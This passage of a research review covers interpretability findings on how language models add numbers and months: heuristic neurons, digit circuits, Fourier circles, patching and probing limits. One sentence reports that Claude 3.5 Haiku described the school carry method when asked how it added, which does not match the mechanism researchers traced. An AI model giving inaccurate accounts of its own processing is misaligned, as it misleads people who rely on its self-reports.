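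*All for One* notes that the heuristics study is also limited to prompts with two numbers and an equals sign. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, partly addressed this by giving three Llama 3 models the same problems as equations, Python code and word problems. Many of the important neurons were the same in all three formats. When Llama 3 8B solved an addition in one format but not as an equation, copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer into the failed run corrected more than 97% of the errors. Copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. The copied activations came from a run on the same two numbers, so they already contained information about the answer. The experiment therefore shows that these neurons deliver the answer in every format, but not how they compute it.

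Naganna and colleagues also found that, for additions written as equations, nearly 80% of the rule labels they assigned describe a property of the sum, such as its digits, remainder or range. The others describe one or both of the numbers being added.

### A separate calculation for each digit

Levy and Geva's probes could read the individual digits of a number but not its whole value. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) asked whether models also calculate digit by digit, even when a three-digit number is a single token.

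Researchers looked for MLP neurons whose activation depends on the digits in one position. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both have 7 + 1 in the units, so a neuron that works on the units should respond similarly to both. They then patched the activations of all the neurons for one position from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units have their own neurons, copying those neurons' activations from the second sum into the first should change 578 to 573.

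| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The table shows how often a patch produced exactly the intended answer. These rates are far too high for chance, but the digits are not completely separated. In Llama 3 8B, patching the units also added 10.6 percentage points to the probability of answers with both the units and the tens from the other sum. The groups are also very large. On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the digit groups, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%.

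The main experiments left out sums with carries, which are harder for this account to explain. In 36 + 59, the tens digit is 9 rather than 8 because 6 + 9 carries a 1, so neurons that processed only the tens digits would get it wrong. Baeumel and colleagues conclude from a supplementary experiment on Llama 3 8B that the model uses the same mechanisms for sums with carries.

Two later papers look at carries more closely. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines sums of several numbers and finds that activations cluster around the ten possible digits, then separate within each cluster by the incoming carry. Errors are common between clusters. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that the training data of large pre-trained models never required them to learn a systematic carry. A small transformer trained only on multiplication learned an explicit representation of the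 carry when the digits of its answers were separated by spaces.

### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's MLPs with a trained substitute whose units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons, and mapped which features activate which others. Baeumel and colleagues describe the result as a dual-pathway mechanism.

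To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths. One path estimates the sum's rough size, with features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activating a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, like an entry in a memorised addition table, which then activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the paths lead to 95.

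The model doesn't need an explicit carry here. The candidates ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 5. If the estimate were 89, 85 would be closest, and the model would make the same error of 10 that is common in GPT-J.

The researchers checked the paths by reversing particular features. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the answer changed to 98. Reversing "ends in 9" changed the answer to 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

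The feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside written sums. In a list of academic citations, it helps to predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. But when asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

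The table entries may exist because simple units cannot detect a sum in one step. Suppose a unit is active when its input is above zero, and that input is a quantity that depends on a plus another that depends on b. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use 1 and 2 as a, and 3 and 4 as b. If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the total is positive, so it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Such a unit therefore needs an intermediate step to detect a sum of 5, and table entries can provide one. Llama's gated neurons are less restricted because they can multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b.

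### Rules or rotation

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron might take cos(2π(s − 95)/100) as its input, where s is the sum, and be active when this value is above 0.9. Among sums from 3 to 187, it would respond only to sums from 88 to 102, so a researcher looking for rules might label it "the sum is between 88 and 102". Similarly, a neuron that follows a wave with period 2 could be labeled "odd sum", and one with period 10 could be labeled "ends in 5".

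The modulo-113 network would also look like a bag of heuristics, because most of its MLP neurons follow waves at a single frequency and so respond to simple patterns in the inputs. Finding simple neurons therefore doesn't rule out a rotation, which depends on whether the neurons' outputs add up to a point at the right angle.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that fall into groups by period. The outputs of each group add up to the angle of the sum (the next section covers this experiment). Many heuristic neurons may therefore be parts of a rotation, as the neurons of the toy network are.

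Digit groups partly fit the same explanation. The last digit repeats every 10 numbers and the tens digit every 100, so neurons that follow waves with periods 10 and 100 would also respond to particular digits. A circle with period 100 needs no separate step for carrying from the ones to the tens, because adding 36/100 of a turn to 59/100 of a turn gives 95/100 directly.

Some findings don't fit a pure rotation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for numbers that start with 9, which include 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999 and so don't recur at regular intervals. The wave formulas for GPT-J's neurons lose about a quarter of the performance. In an ideal Clock, a candidate's score depends only on its distance from the right answer, so every pair of numbers should be equally easy, but all three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested do worse on larger numbers. The heuristic neurons that Nikankin and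 colleagues describe also miss some of the cases they should cover. These models most likely combine an approximate rotation with other rules, in proportions that differ from model to model.

### Comparison with the toy Clock

GPT-J is the pre-trained model with the most complete step-by-step account, so it allows the most direct comparison.

| Step | Modulo-113 network | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Representing a and b | Five circles with periods unrelated to decimal notation | Circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a line |
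| Bringing a and b together | One attention layer | A few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 |
| Combining the angles | Products of waves, in one attention layer and one MLP | MLPs in layers 14 to 18, by an unknown method |
| Scoring the answers | One matrix, with scores that peak at the right answer | MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with peaks at every tenth number |
| Size of the sum | Irrelevant, because sums wrap at 113 | Necessary, because sums don't wrap |

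The first two steps match well, apart from the periods and the line. In the third, only the input and the result match. *All for One* (2025) also finds that language models do mental arithmetic at the last token, using information from the other tokens, so GPT-J is not the only model that divides the work this way. Models may differ in where they do the work, since Zhou and colleagues concluded that attention plays a large role in determining the last digit. One possible explanation is that some attention heads pass on a sum that earlier MLPs have already computed, as five of GPT-J's important heads do.

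GPT-J's four periods have a clear drawback. The scores below are for an ideal Clock that weights those periods equally and omits the linear component.

| Distance from the right answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

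In the modulo-113 network, the best wrong answer scores 2.59 out of 5. For ordinary addition, an answer off by 10 scores 3.81 out of 4, because the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 give it the same score as the right answer. This is GPT-J's most common error. An answer off by 100 ties with the right one, so only the line, or some other measure of size, can separate 95 from 195.

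## Months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B

Calendar questions wrap around, so six months after August is February. This is addition modulo 12, and language models place the months on a circle, which makes it the closest natural match to the toy network's task. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds 8 and 6 to get 14, as it would for an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 into February. It does not start at August and rotate by half a turn, as one might expect.

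### Circles for months and weekdays

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found the circles during a general search for structure in activations. It used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation into a few components from a large dictionary. It then grouped the components that point in similar directions and examined the shape each group forms. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles, with all seven weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century in order. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months.

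Engels and colleagues then gave models questions such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, got 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions right. Mistral 7B got 125 and 31. GPT-2 got 10 and 8, about what guessing would give, even though it has circles for both months and weekdays.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, the researchers changed the activation at the month's token. They moved it to another month's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the scores towards the new answer almost as much as swapping in the other month's whole activation.

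The models therefore read the starting month from the circle, but they might not use the circle to do the addition. Moving the activation from August to September would have the same effect on a model that read the month from the circle, converted it to a number and then added, because the number would change from 8 to 9.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents continuous time, because in Mistral "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubted the interpretation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing a weekday halfway towards the next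 one changed the model's guess of a train's departure time by about a minute, while an equally large push outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states rather than a continuous ring. This fits a model that uses the circle mainly to look up which day it is. It doesn't rule out rotation, since the modulo-113 network also has only 113 separate inputs.

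### Where the model combines the month and the offset

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. They also gave it ordinary sums of two numbers up to 100. For offsets within one cycle, the model got 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions right. It mostly fails when a prompt explicitly asks for a remainder.

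The model's mistakes are the first evidence against rotation. Of the 144 month questions with offsets up to 12, it correctly answered all 66 whose answer falls in the same year, but only about two thirds of the 78 that count past December. On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so a model that used rotation should be equally accurate on both kinds.

To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in the residual stream carry a particular piece of information. It starts with two prompts and patches only a small subspace from one into the other. Suppose the model is answering "six months after August" and the patch comes from "three months after January". The result should depend on what the subspace carries:

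| What the subspace carries | Question the model should now answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting month | Six months after January | July |
| Offset | Three months after August | November |
| Result | Three months after January | April |

The patched activation is

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁),

where h₁ is the activation from the original prompt, h₂ is the one from the other prompt, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions that span the subspace. The model's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts R until the patches produce the expected answers as often as possible. Unlike an ordinary probe, the search therefore selects directions for their effect on the output.

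Feucht and colleagues ran a separate search for each task and each kind of information, at every layer, at the last token of the prompt. The results pointed to the MLP in layer 18 of 32, counting from 0. The table shows how often the best patches produced the expected answer on held-out pairs of prompts.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
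| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

These subspaces have 8 to 16 dimensions out of 4,096. After the MLP, the success rate for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points, so this MLP seems to combine the two inputs. In ordinary sums, the two numbers are harder to change separately, perhaps because the model has already partly combined them.

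The held-out pairs are a fairly weak check for overfitting. The model answers fewer than 200 of the month prompts correctly, and the search used thousands of training pairs built from those prompts, so the test pairs mostly recombine prompts already used in training. The experiments that transfer information from one task to another are a harder test.

If the model rotated along the month circle, the answer's position on that circle should appear at layer 18, where the inputs come together. Feucht and colleagues trained circular probes like those of Engels and colleagues and found the starting month's circle at that month's token throughout the model. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The probes only covered the five directions along which the activations vary most, so they could have missed a circle at layer 18 that accounts for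 less of the variation.

### Exchanging sums and months

If layer 18 produces an ordinary sum, its result for a calendar question should be interchangeable with its result for the matching addition. Feucht and colleagues tested this in both directions by patching the subspaces that carry the two results.

They first patched activations from addition prompts into calendar questions. Inserting the result of 6+8 into any month question should produce February, because 14 is two more than 12. The best patches gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without patching. The model didn't write "14" in response to the month prompts, so the later layers must have converted the inserted sum into a month.

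The opposite patch puts the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated addition, and the model writes 14 (8 + 6). Across month questions, it wrote the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never wrote a month. It often wrote one of these numbers even when it had answered the original month question incorrectly.

This patch also separates sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 3 and 15 both give March and have the same position on a circle of 12 months, but patches from questions with a sum of 3 made the model write 3, and those from questions with a sum of 15 made it write 15. If the model had already rotated to March, the two sums would have been indistinguishable.

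The extra 100 probably appears because decimal circles alone cannot separate 14 from 114, just as they could not separate 95 from 195. Calendar sums are small, so the model never needs to represent the hundreds.

Weekdays are less tidy because it is unclear how the model numbers them. Feucht and colleagues expected Monday to count as 1, but the patched sums came out four too high, as if Monday were 5. In a later experiment, the results were most consistent when Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. They don't claim to understand the numbering. The two schemes agree on last digits over part of their range. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10 and the following Monday is 12, which have the same last digits as 0 and 2. A model that mostly ignores the tens digit in weekday sums could therefore fit both schemes.

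### Steering with features from addition

The search shows that the subspaces carry the sum, but not how they represent it. To find out, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary additions to read the sine and cosine of the sum at every period from 1 to 150. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out. Longer periods gave a strong but more diffuse signal, and the researchers kept 50 and 100 because these fit decimal notation. When they applied the same probes to layer 18 during calendar questions, they found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, even though months repeat every 12 and weekdays every 7.

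They then used the probes to change answers. For "six months after August", the sum is 14. To make the model treat it as 6 and answer "June", they moved the activation from 4/5 to 1/5 of a turn on the circle with period 5, from 4/10 to 6/10 on the circle with period 10, and so on for the other periods. On average, the most likely answer followed the target for months, weekdays and hours. The probes had been fitted only to additions, so overfitting to the calendar prompts can't explain the effect.

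To steer the model, however, Feucht and colleagues had to make each circle's radius ten times its normal size, which takes the activations far outside their usual range. Results also varied by prompt, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January". A crude disturbance would not push the answer to the specific month intended, so the features do affect the calculation. But the need for such a large radius suggests that the model also has other information about the answer, which the steering leaves in place.

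### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. Each neuron in Llama's gated MLP adds a fixed output vector to the residual stream, scaled by the product of the neuron's two weighted sums. They measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies inside the subspace that carries the result of an addition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random vector would score about 0.06. They chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, exceeded it.

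The same procedure found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All except one of the hour neurons were among the 28. The neurons that Naganna and colleagues found were shared across prompt formats also form a small core, since the overlap was largest when they kept only the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer.

The 28 neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 that is active when the model computes the time seven hours after 06:00 is also active when it computes the time seven hours after 16:00. Each cluster writes to the plane that the addition probes found for its period, and the clusters' output vectors are perpendicular to one another.

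Neurons compute the sum together, in clusters that share a period. For "four hours after 18:00", each neuron in the period-5 cluster contributes an arrow in the cluster's plane, and the arrows add up to one that points to 2/5 of a turn, the position of 22. The clusters for other periods do the same in their own planes.

The neurons also show how the model can combine two inputs, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one weighted sum that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the offset. In one neuron, the first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is active when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5. Their product therefore responds to inputs such as six hours after 15:00.

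To test how much the model depends on these neurons, Feucht and colleagues set their activations to zero. In a second test, they kept the 28 and set every other neuron in the layer-18 MLP to zero. The table gives accuracies for offsets within one cycle. (The accuracy of the intact model on hours is slightly lower here than the 97% reported above.)

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in that MLP | Chance |
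|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The two tests support each other. Removing roughly 14,000 other neurons did much less damage than removing these 28, so disturbing the layer doesn't explain the damage by itself. But both tests left the rest of the model intact, so the 28 neurons are not enough to answer the questions without the other layers. Accuracy without them remained well above chance, so the model has other ways to get some answers.

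The drop in addition accuracy from 95% to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods, which would help to determine the size of a sum. The 28 neurons also mattered for wordings not used to select them. For example, removing them reduced accuracy from 51% to 34% on questions about a birthday some months away.

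Two of the neurons have period 2 and track whether the sum is even or odd. Without them, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. Short waves play the same role in GPT-2-XL.

### Ordinary addition, then conversion

Llama therefore uses circles, as the toy network does, but in a different algorithm. In the modulo-113 network, the rotation itself performs the wrap-around. Llama's circles have decimal periods. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 14 and 2 are at different positions, so the model needs a further step to turn 14 into February.

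Feucht and colleagues did not work out how this conversion happens, but it seems to be the weak part of the process. For offsets up to 24 months, accuracy was 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36.

In a follow-up study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked whether clearer circles would fix such errors. They extended the month questions to sums of up to 96, and Llama-3.1-8B got 36.3% right. Fine-tuning on the correct answers for sums up to 24 raised its accuracy to 71.9%. It also made the circles with decimal periods more regular, while those with other periods hardly changed.

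Todd and colleagues then trained the model without giving it any correct answers, rewarding it only for arranging the starting month and the offset more neatly on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 at layer 18. Accuracy reached 73.3%. However, a patching test contradicts the idea that untidy circles had caused the errors. When they copied the tidier circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement when they instead copied the 16 directions in which the activations had changed most.

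The training must therefore have changed something outside the circles it targeted, plausibly the conversion step. The patching test may also understate the role of the circles, because it replaced the inputs and not their sum. Feucht and colleagues found that changing the inputs had little effect once the layer-18 MLP had combined them, so the test's result depends heavily on whether the patch came before or after that MLP.

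The detailed account covers only one model and three cyclic concepts. All its questions involve counting forwards, so it doesn't show how Llama computes "four months before July" or the number of months between two dates.

### The late circle and other models

The model doesn't use the month circle to do addition, but the circle that appears in the late layers does affect its answer. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved Llama's activations at layer 28 along a curve through the average positions of the weekdays. As they moved from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving in a straight line between the same endpoints made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. The model has already determined its answer by this layer,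 so the experiment shows that the circle controls which day the model names, but not that the model uses it to calculate.

Interventions in other models show a similar change with depth. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) studied months, weekdays and a 12-hour clock in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models answered 95%, 85% and 70% of the month questions correctly, respectively. To turn January into February, Haim and McNamee added the difference between the two months' average activations. They did this either at the token for the starting month or at the last token, where they used January and February as answers instead of starting months.

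In all three models, changing the starting month worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the answer worked in the last third. The switch was sharp and came at nearly the same depth for all three tasks. In Llama, that depth is around layer 21, shortly before the layers where Feucht and colleagues could find the answer's circle. In the late layers, Haim and McNamee could also change the answer by altering only the activation's direction, while altering only its length had almost no effect.

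Mistral and Qwen thus move from inputs to answers at a similar depth to Llama. But Haim and McNamee didn't look for an intermediate sum, so it is still unknown whether Mistral and Qwen also compute 14. A model that rotated directly from August to February could show the same pattern.

In a later paper, *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) found less sharing of neurons between tasks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked the model to move one or two steps forwards or backwards through cycles such as months, musical notes and the columns of a chessboard. For each of seven tasks, they searched separately for a small set of neurons in layer 20 that was enough to preserve most of the model's performance. For a typical pair of tasks, only about 12% of the neurons in the two sets combined were in both. In Llama, by comparison, all 16 month neurons are among the 28 addition neurons,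 an overlap of 57%.

The sets of neurons could still partly substitute for one another. Desai and Pendharkar switched off one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, then gave those neurons their activations from the first task. This repaired much more of the damage when both tasks required the same step, such as moving two forward, than when the steps differed. The difference averaged 0.65 on a scale where 1 means full repair.

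The two studies differ in too many ways to contradict each other directly. Steps of one or two may not require addition, since a model could simply learn that March follows February. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons by what they write, while Desai and Pendharkar searched for any small set that was sufficient, and more than one set may be sufficient. Desai and Pendharkar also tested Llama, but only ten comparisons met their criteria, all at layer 14, four layers before the 28 neurons.

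## What a successful probe does and does not show

In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a circular probe can read the answer to a month question from a circle of twelve months, but the model does the addition in earlier layers and on different circles. A probe can therefore work and still suggest the wrong account of how a model computes. Researchers studying language in neural networks encountered this problem years before anyone probed for circles of numbers.

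In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a probe might learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict the tags. ELMo could not represent these newly invented tags, so a probe had to memorise each word's tag.

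| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% |

The two probes are equally good on the real task, but the neural network does almost as well on the random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Testing number probes on numbers that were not in the training data, as Levy and Geva did, removes most of this worry, because memorising the training numbers doesn't help with new ones.

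Even a probe that memorises nothing may detect information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' activations.

### Reading one number through another

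Kumar and colleagues tested the same activations for decodability, shape, ownership and causal use. They gave GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B additions and multiplications of numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the problems each model solved. They listed 108 quantities that might matter, such as digits, carries and partial products, and looked for each at five layers, always at the equals sign. They repeated the analysis with two kinds of preprocessing. Each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing counts as one case.

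The decodability test averages the activations over all problems that share a value of some quantity, for example all problems whose answers end in 1. The quantity passes if these averages differ more than they do after shuffling the values. The directions in which the averages differ form the probe's subspace, which typically has about nine dimensions.

Without preprocessing, probes succeeded in almost every case that could be tested. Of 1,620 cases, 89% were decodable, 155 had too few examples to test, and 20 failed.

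The problem 23 × 17 = 391 shows why this test is so easy to pass. The answer ends in 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. Suppose a model represents the product of the two last digits but does not separately represent the answer's last digit. That product must be 1, 21 or 81 if the answer ends in 1, and 7 or 27 if the answer ends in 7. The average activation for answers ending in 1 will almost certainly differ from the average for answers ending in 7, because the two averages are taken over different products. A probe for the last digit therefore succeeds by reading the product.

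Overlap of this kind is common. Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of pairs of quantities had subspaces that were clearly closer together than random ones.

### Ribbons and tori

Kumar and colleagues tested for shape by fitting several curves to the activations inside each probe's subspace and comparing how well each explained the data, with a penalty for unnecessary flexibility. The table shows the main candidates for a quantity with value v. Each curve is a weighted combination of the terms listed.

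| Shape | Terms | Best fit in |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T) | 4 cases |
| Helix with one period | the circle's terms and v | 2 cases |
| Ribbon | the helix's terms, v·cos(2πv/T) and v·sin(2πv/T) | 1,208 cases |
| Torus | two circles with different periods | 230 cases |

In the remaining 13 of the 1,457 cases, a smooth curve with no repetition fitted best. All 338 comparisons with the strongest evidence favoured a ribbon or a torus.

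A plain circle is too simple for two-digit numbers in ordinary arithmetic because it leaves out their size, which the ribbon can also represent. The last digit alone doesn't need a line, but its pattern can combine waves with several periods, such as the two in a torus, rather than the single wave of a circle.

It is less clear why the ribbon does better than the helix. The two differ only in that the ribbon's radius changes with v. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the activations at the equals sign have already begun to turn towards the answer's output direction, but they haven't tested this.

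None of this refutes the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. A ribbon becomes a helix when its last two terms have zero weight, so it can always fit at least as well. With thousands of problems in the data, even a slight change in radius can improve the ribbon's fit enough to outweigh the penalty for the extra terms. The helix in this comparison also had only one period, while theirs has four. The comparison therefore shows that a one-period helix is too simple, which their formula already implied.

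### Owned and inherited shapes

The ownership test is meant to detect cases like 391, where the shape found for one quantity may come from another. Before running any experiments, Kumar and colleagues listed the related quantities for 46 of the 108. For the last digit of 391, the list includes 23, 17, their last digits, the product of those digits (21) and the carry 2. They removed the subspaces of the related quantities from the activations and fitted the shape again. If the shape's advantage over the smooth curve grew, they called it owned, and otherwise inherited. Of 1,330 shapes, 253 (19%) were owned and the rest were inherited.

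| Quantity | Cases | Owned | Passed all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number, smaller number or difference | 252 | 108 | 10 |
| Column sums including the incoming carry | 180 | 49 | 7 |
| Column sums without the carry | 151 | 30 | 7 |
| The two numbers themselves | 124 | 25 | 17 |
| Digits of the two numbers | 298 | 33 | 2 |
| Partial products | 98 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum of the two numbers | 10 | 3 | 0 |
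| Digits of the answer | 129 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries | 88 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for answer digits don't show that models lack separate representations of them. In multiplication, the average for each last digit is a mixture of the averages for certain products, so the directions that separate the last digits lie within those that separate the products. Removing the products' directions therefore removes the last digit too, even if the model represents that digit separately. Kumar and colleagues expected this result for 391 and warn that the removal can delete directions that belong to the quantity itself.

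Conversely, if the list leaves out a related quantity, a shape that comes from that quantity may be wrongly counted as owned. The rule is also strict, because it counts a shape as inherited if its advantage shrinks after the removal, even if the shape still fits well. The 81% figure therefore depends on both the lists and the rule.

### Effects on the answer

To test causation, Kumar and colleagues ablated the probe's whole subspace at the equals sign, and then only the directions that the fitted shape occupies (at most five). Ablating the whole subspace lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, while ablating only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much.

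The shape's share of the subspace's effect on accuracy varies widely between models. For addition, it was 70% in GPT-J but 32% in Llama, where accuracy fell by 6.3 points without the subspace and by 2.0 points without the shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix also explained less in Llama than in GPT-J.

The effects are strongest in the middle layers. Ablating the subspace for six basic quantities in GPT-J's additions lowered performance by 53 points at layer 14 and by less than 2 at layer 4. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the MLPs also begin to produce a helix for the sum at layer 14.

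The model used owned and inherited shapes about equally often. For 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones, ablating the shape changed the answer's score clearly more than ablating random directions did. This makes sense, because a model that gets the final 1 of 391 from the product 21 needs the product's geometry, whichever quantity the researchers were probing for.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests, but this doesn't measure how rarely models use such shapes. About 32% of the cases had the strongest grade of evidence for their shape, 19% were owned and 42% had a causal effect. If these properties were independent, about 33 cases would have all three. The count also covers only the equals sign, not the tokens of the two numbers, where Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix.

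One of the 46 is the sum of the tens digits (2 + 1 = 3 for 23 + 17) in GPT-J at layer 20. Removing the directions of the two digits nearly doubled the ribbon's advantage over the smooth curve. Ablating the ribbon's directions lowered accuracy by 35.5 points. GPT-J seems to represent this sum separately from the two digits and to depend on it for the answer.

### When ablation has no effect

Some quantities that a probe can read seem to have no effect on the network's output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), with at least 20 types of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could also read the number of brackets currently open (depth) and how far apart two brackets are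 in the nesting (distance), though not very accurately.

Removing the depth directions or a few distance directions from the residual stream had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by one. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network's behaviour depends much more on this attention link than on the depth and distance that probes can read.

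Two of their other results complicate this conclusion. When they removed the same kind of directions from the vectors that attention uses to compare positions, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. So the network probably uses these directions to find the bracket. The probes read the output of the last layer, where removing directions is too late to affect the search.

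In the other result, a probe could read the type of the open bracket from the residual stream with 100% accuracy. The network must use this information because it has to write the matching type, and anything attention retrieves can reach the output only through the stream. Yet removing the direction the probe found did far less damage than blocking attention, so a small effect from ablation doesn't prove that a network ignores a quantity.

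In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) explains why deleting the direction a probe reads can leave the information in place. Suppose an activation stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and both a new probe and the network can still read y from the second. Jiang deleted one probe direction in each of 60 runs and then trained new probes. In 58 of the runs, their accuracy was within two percentage points of the original.

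Jiang then deleted the new probe's direction too, trained another probe, and repeated this up to 256 times. One of the networks was Pythia-160M, fine-tuned to track whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd or even. Deleting one direction lowered its accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. Deleting 256 directions removed 71% of its accuracy above chance, while deleting 256 random directions removed 2.4%. Even then, probes could often still recover some of the information.

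Kumar and colleagues ablated whole subspaces, so their results are less vulnerable to this problem. But they note that they would have to remove every copy of a quantity to show that a model needs it.

### Right and wrong answers to the same word problem

The four tests of Kumar and colleagues do not show whether a structure is associated with correct answers. Zhang's earlier correlation between Fourier concentration and accuracy suggested that it is, but a second project page by Zhang, *Concept Probing in Large LLMs*, suggests otherwise.

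Zhang gave two word problems to Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, which have about three billion weights each. One was to find the largest rectangular area a farmer can enclose with a given perimeter, and the other was to find the speed at which a dropped ball hits the ground. Zhang wrote 200 versions of each problem and sampled 32 answers per version. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to the same version, Zhang kept one of each, which produced 632 pairs.

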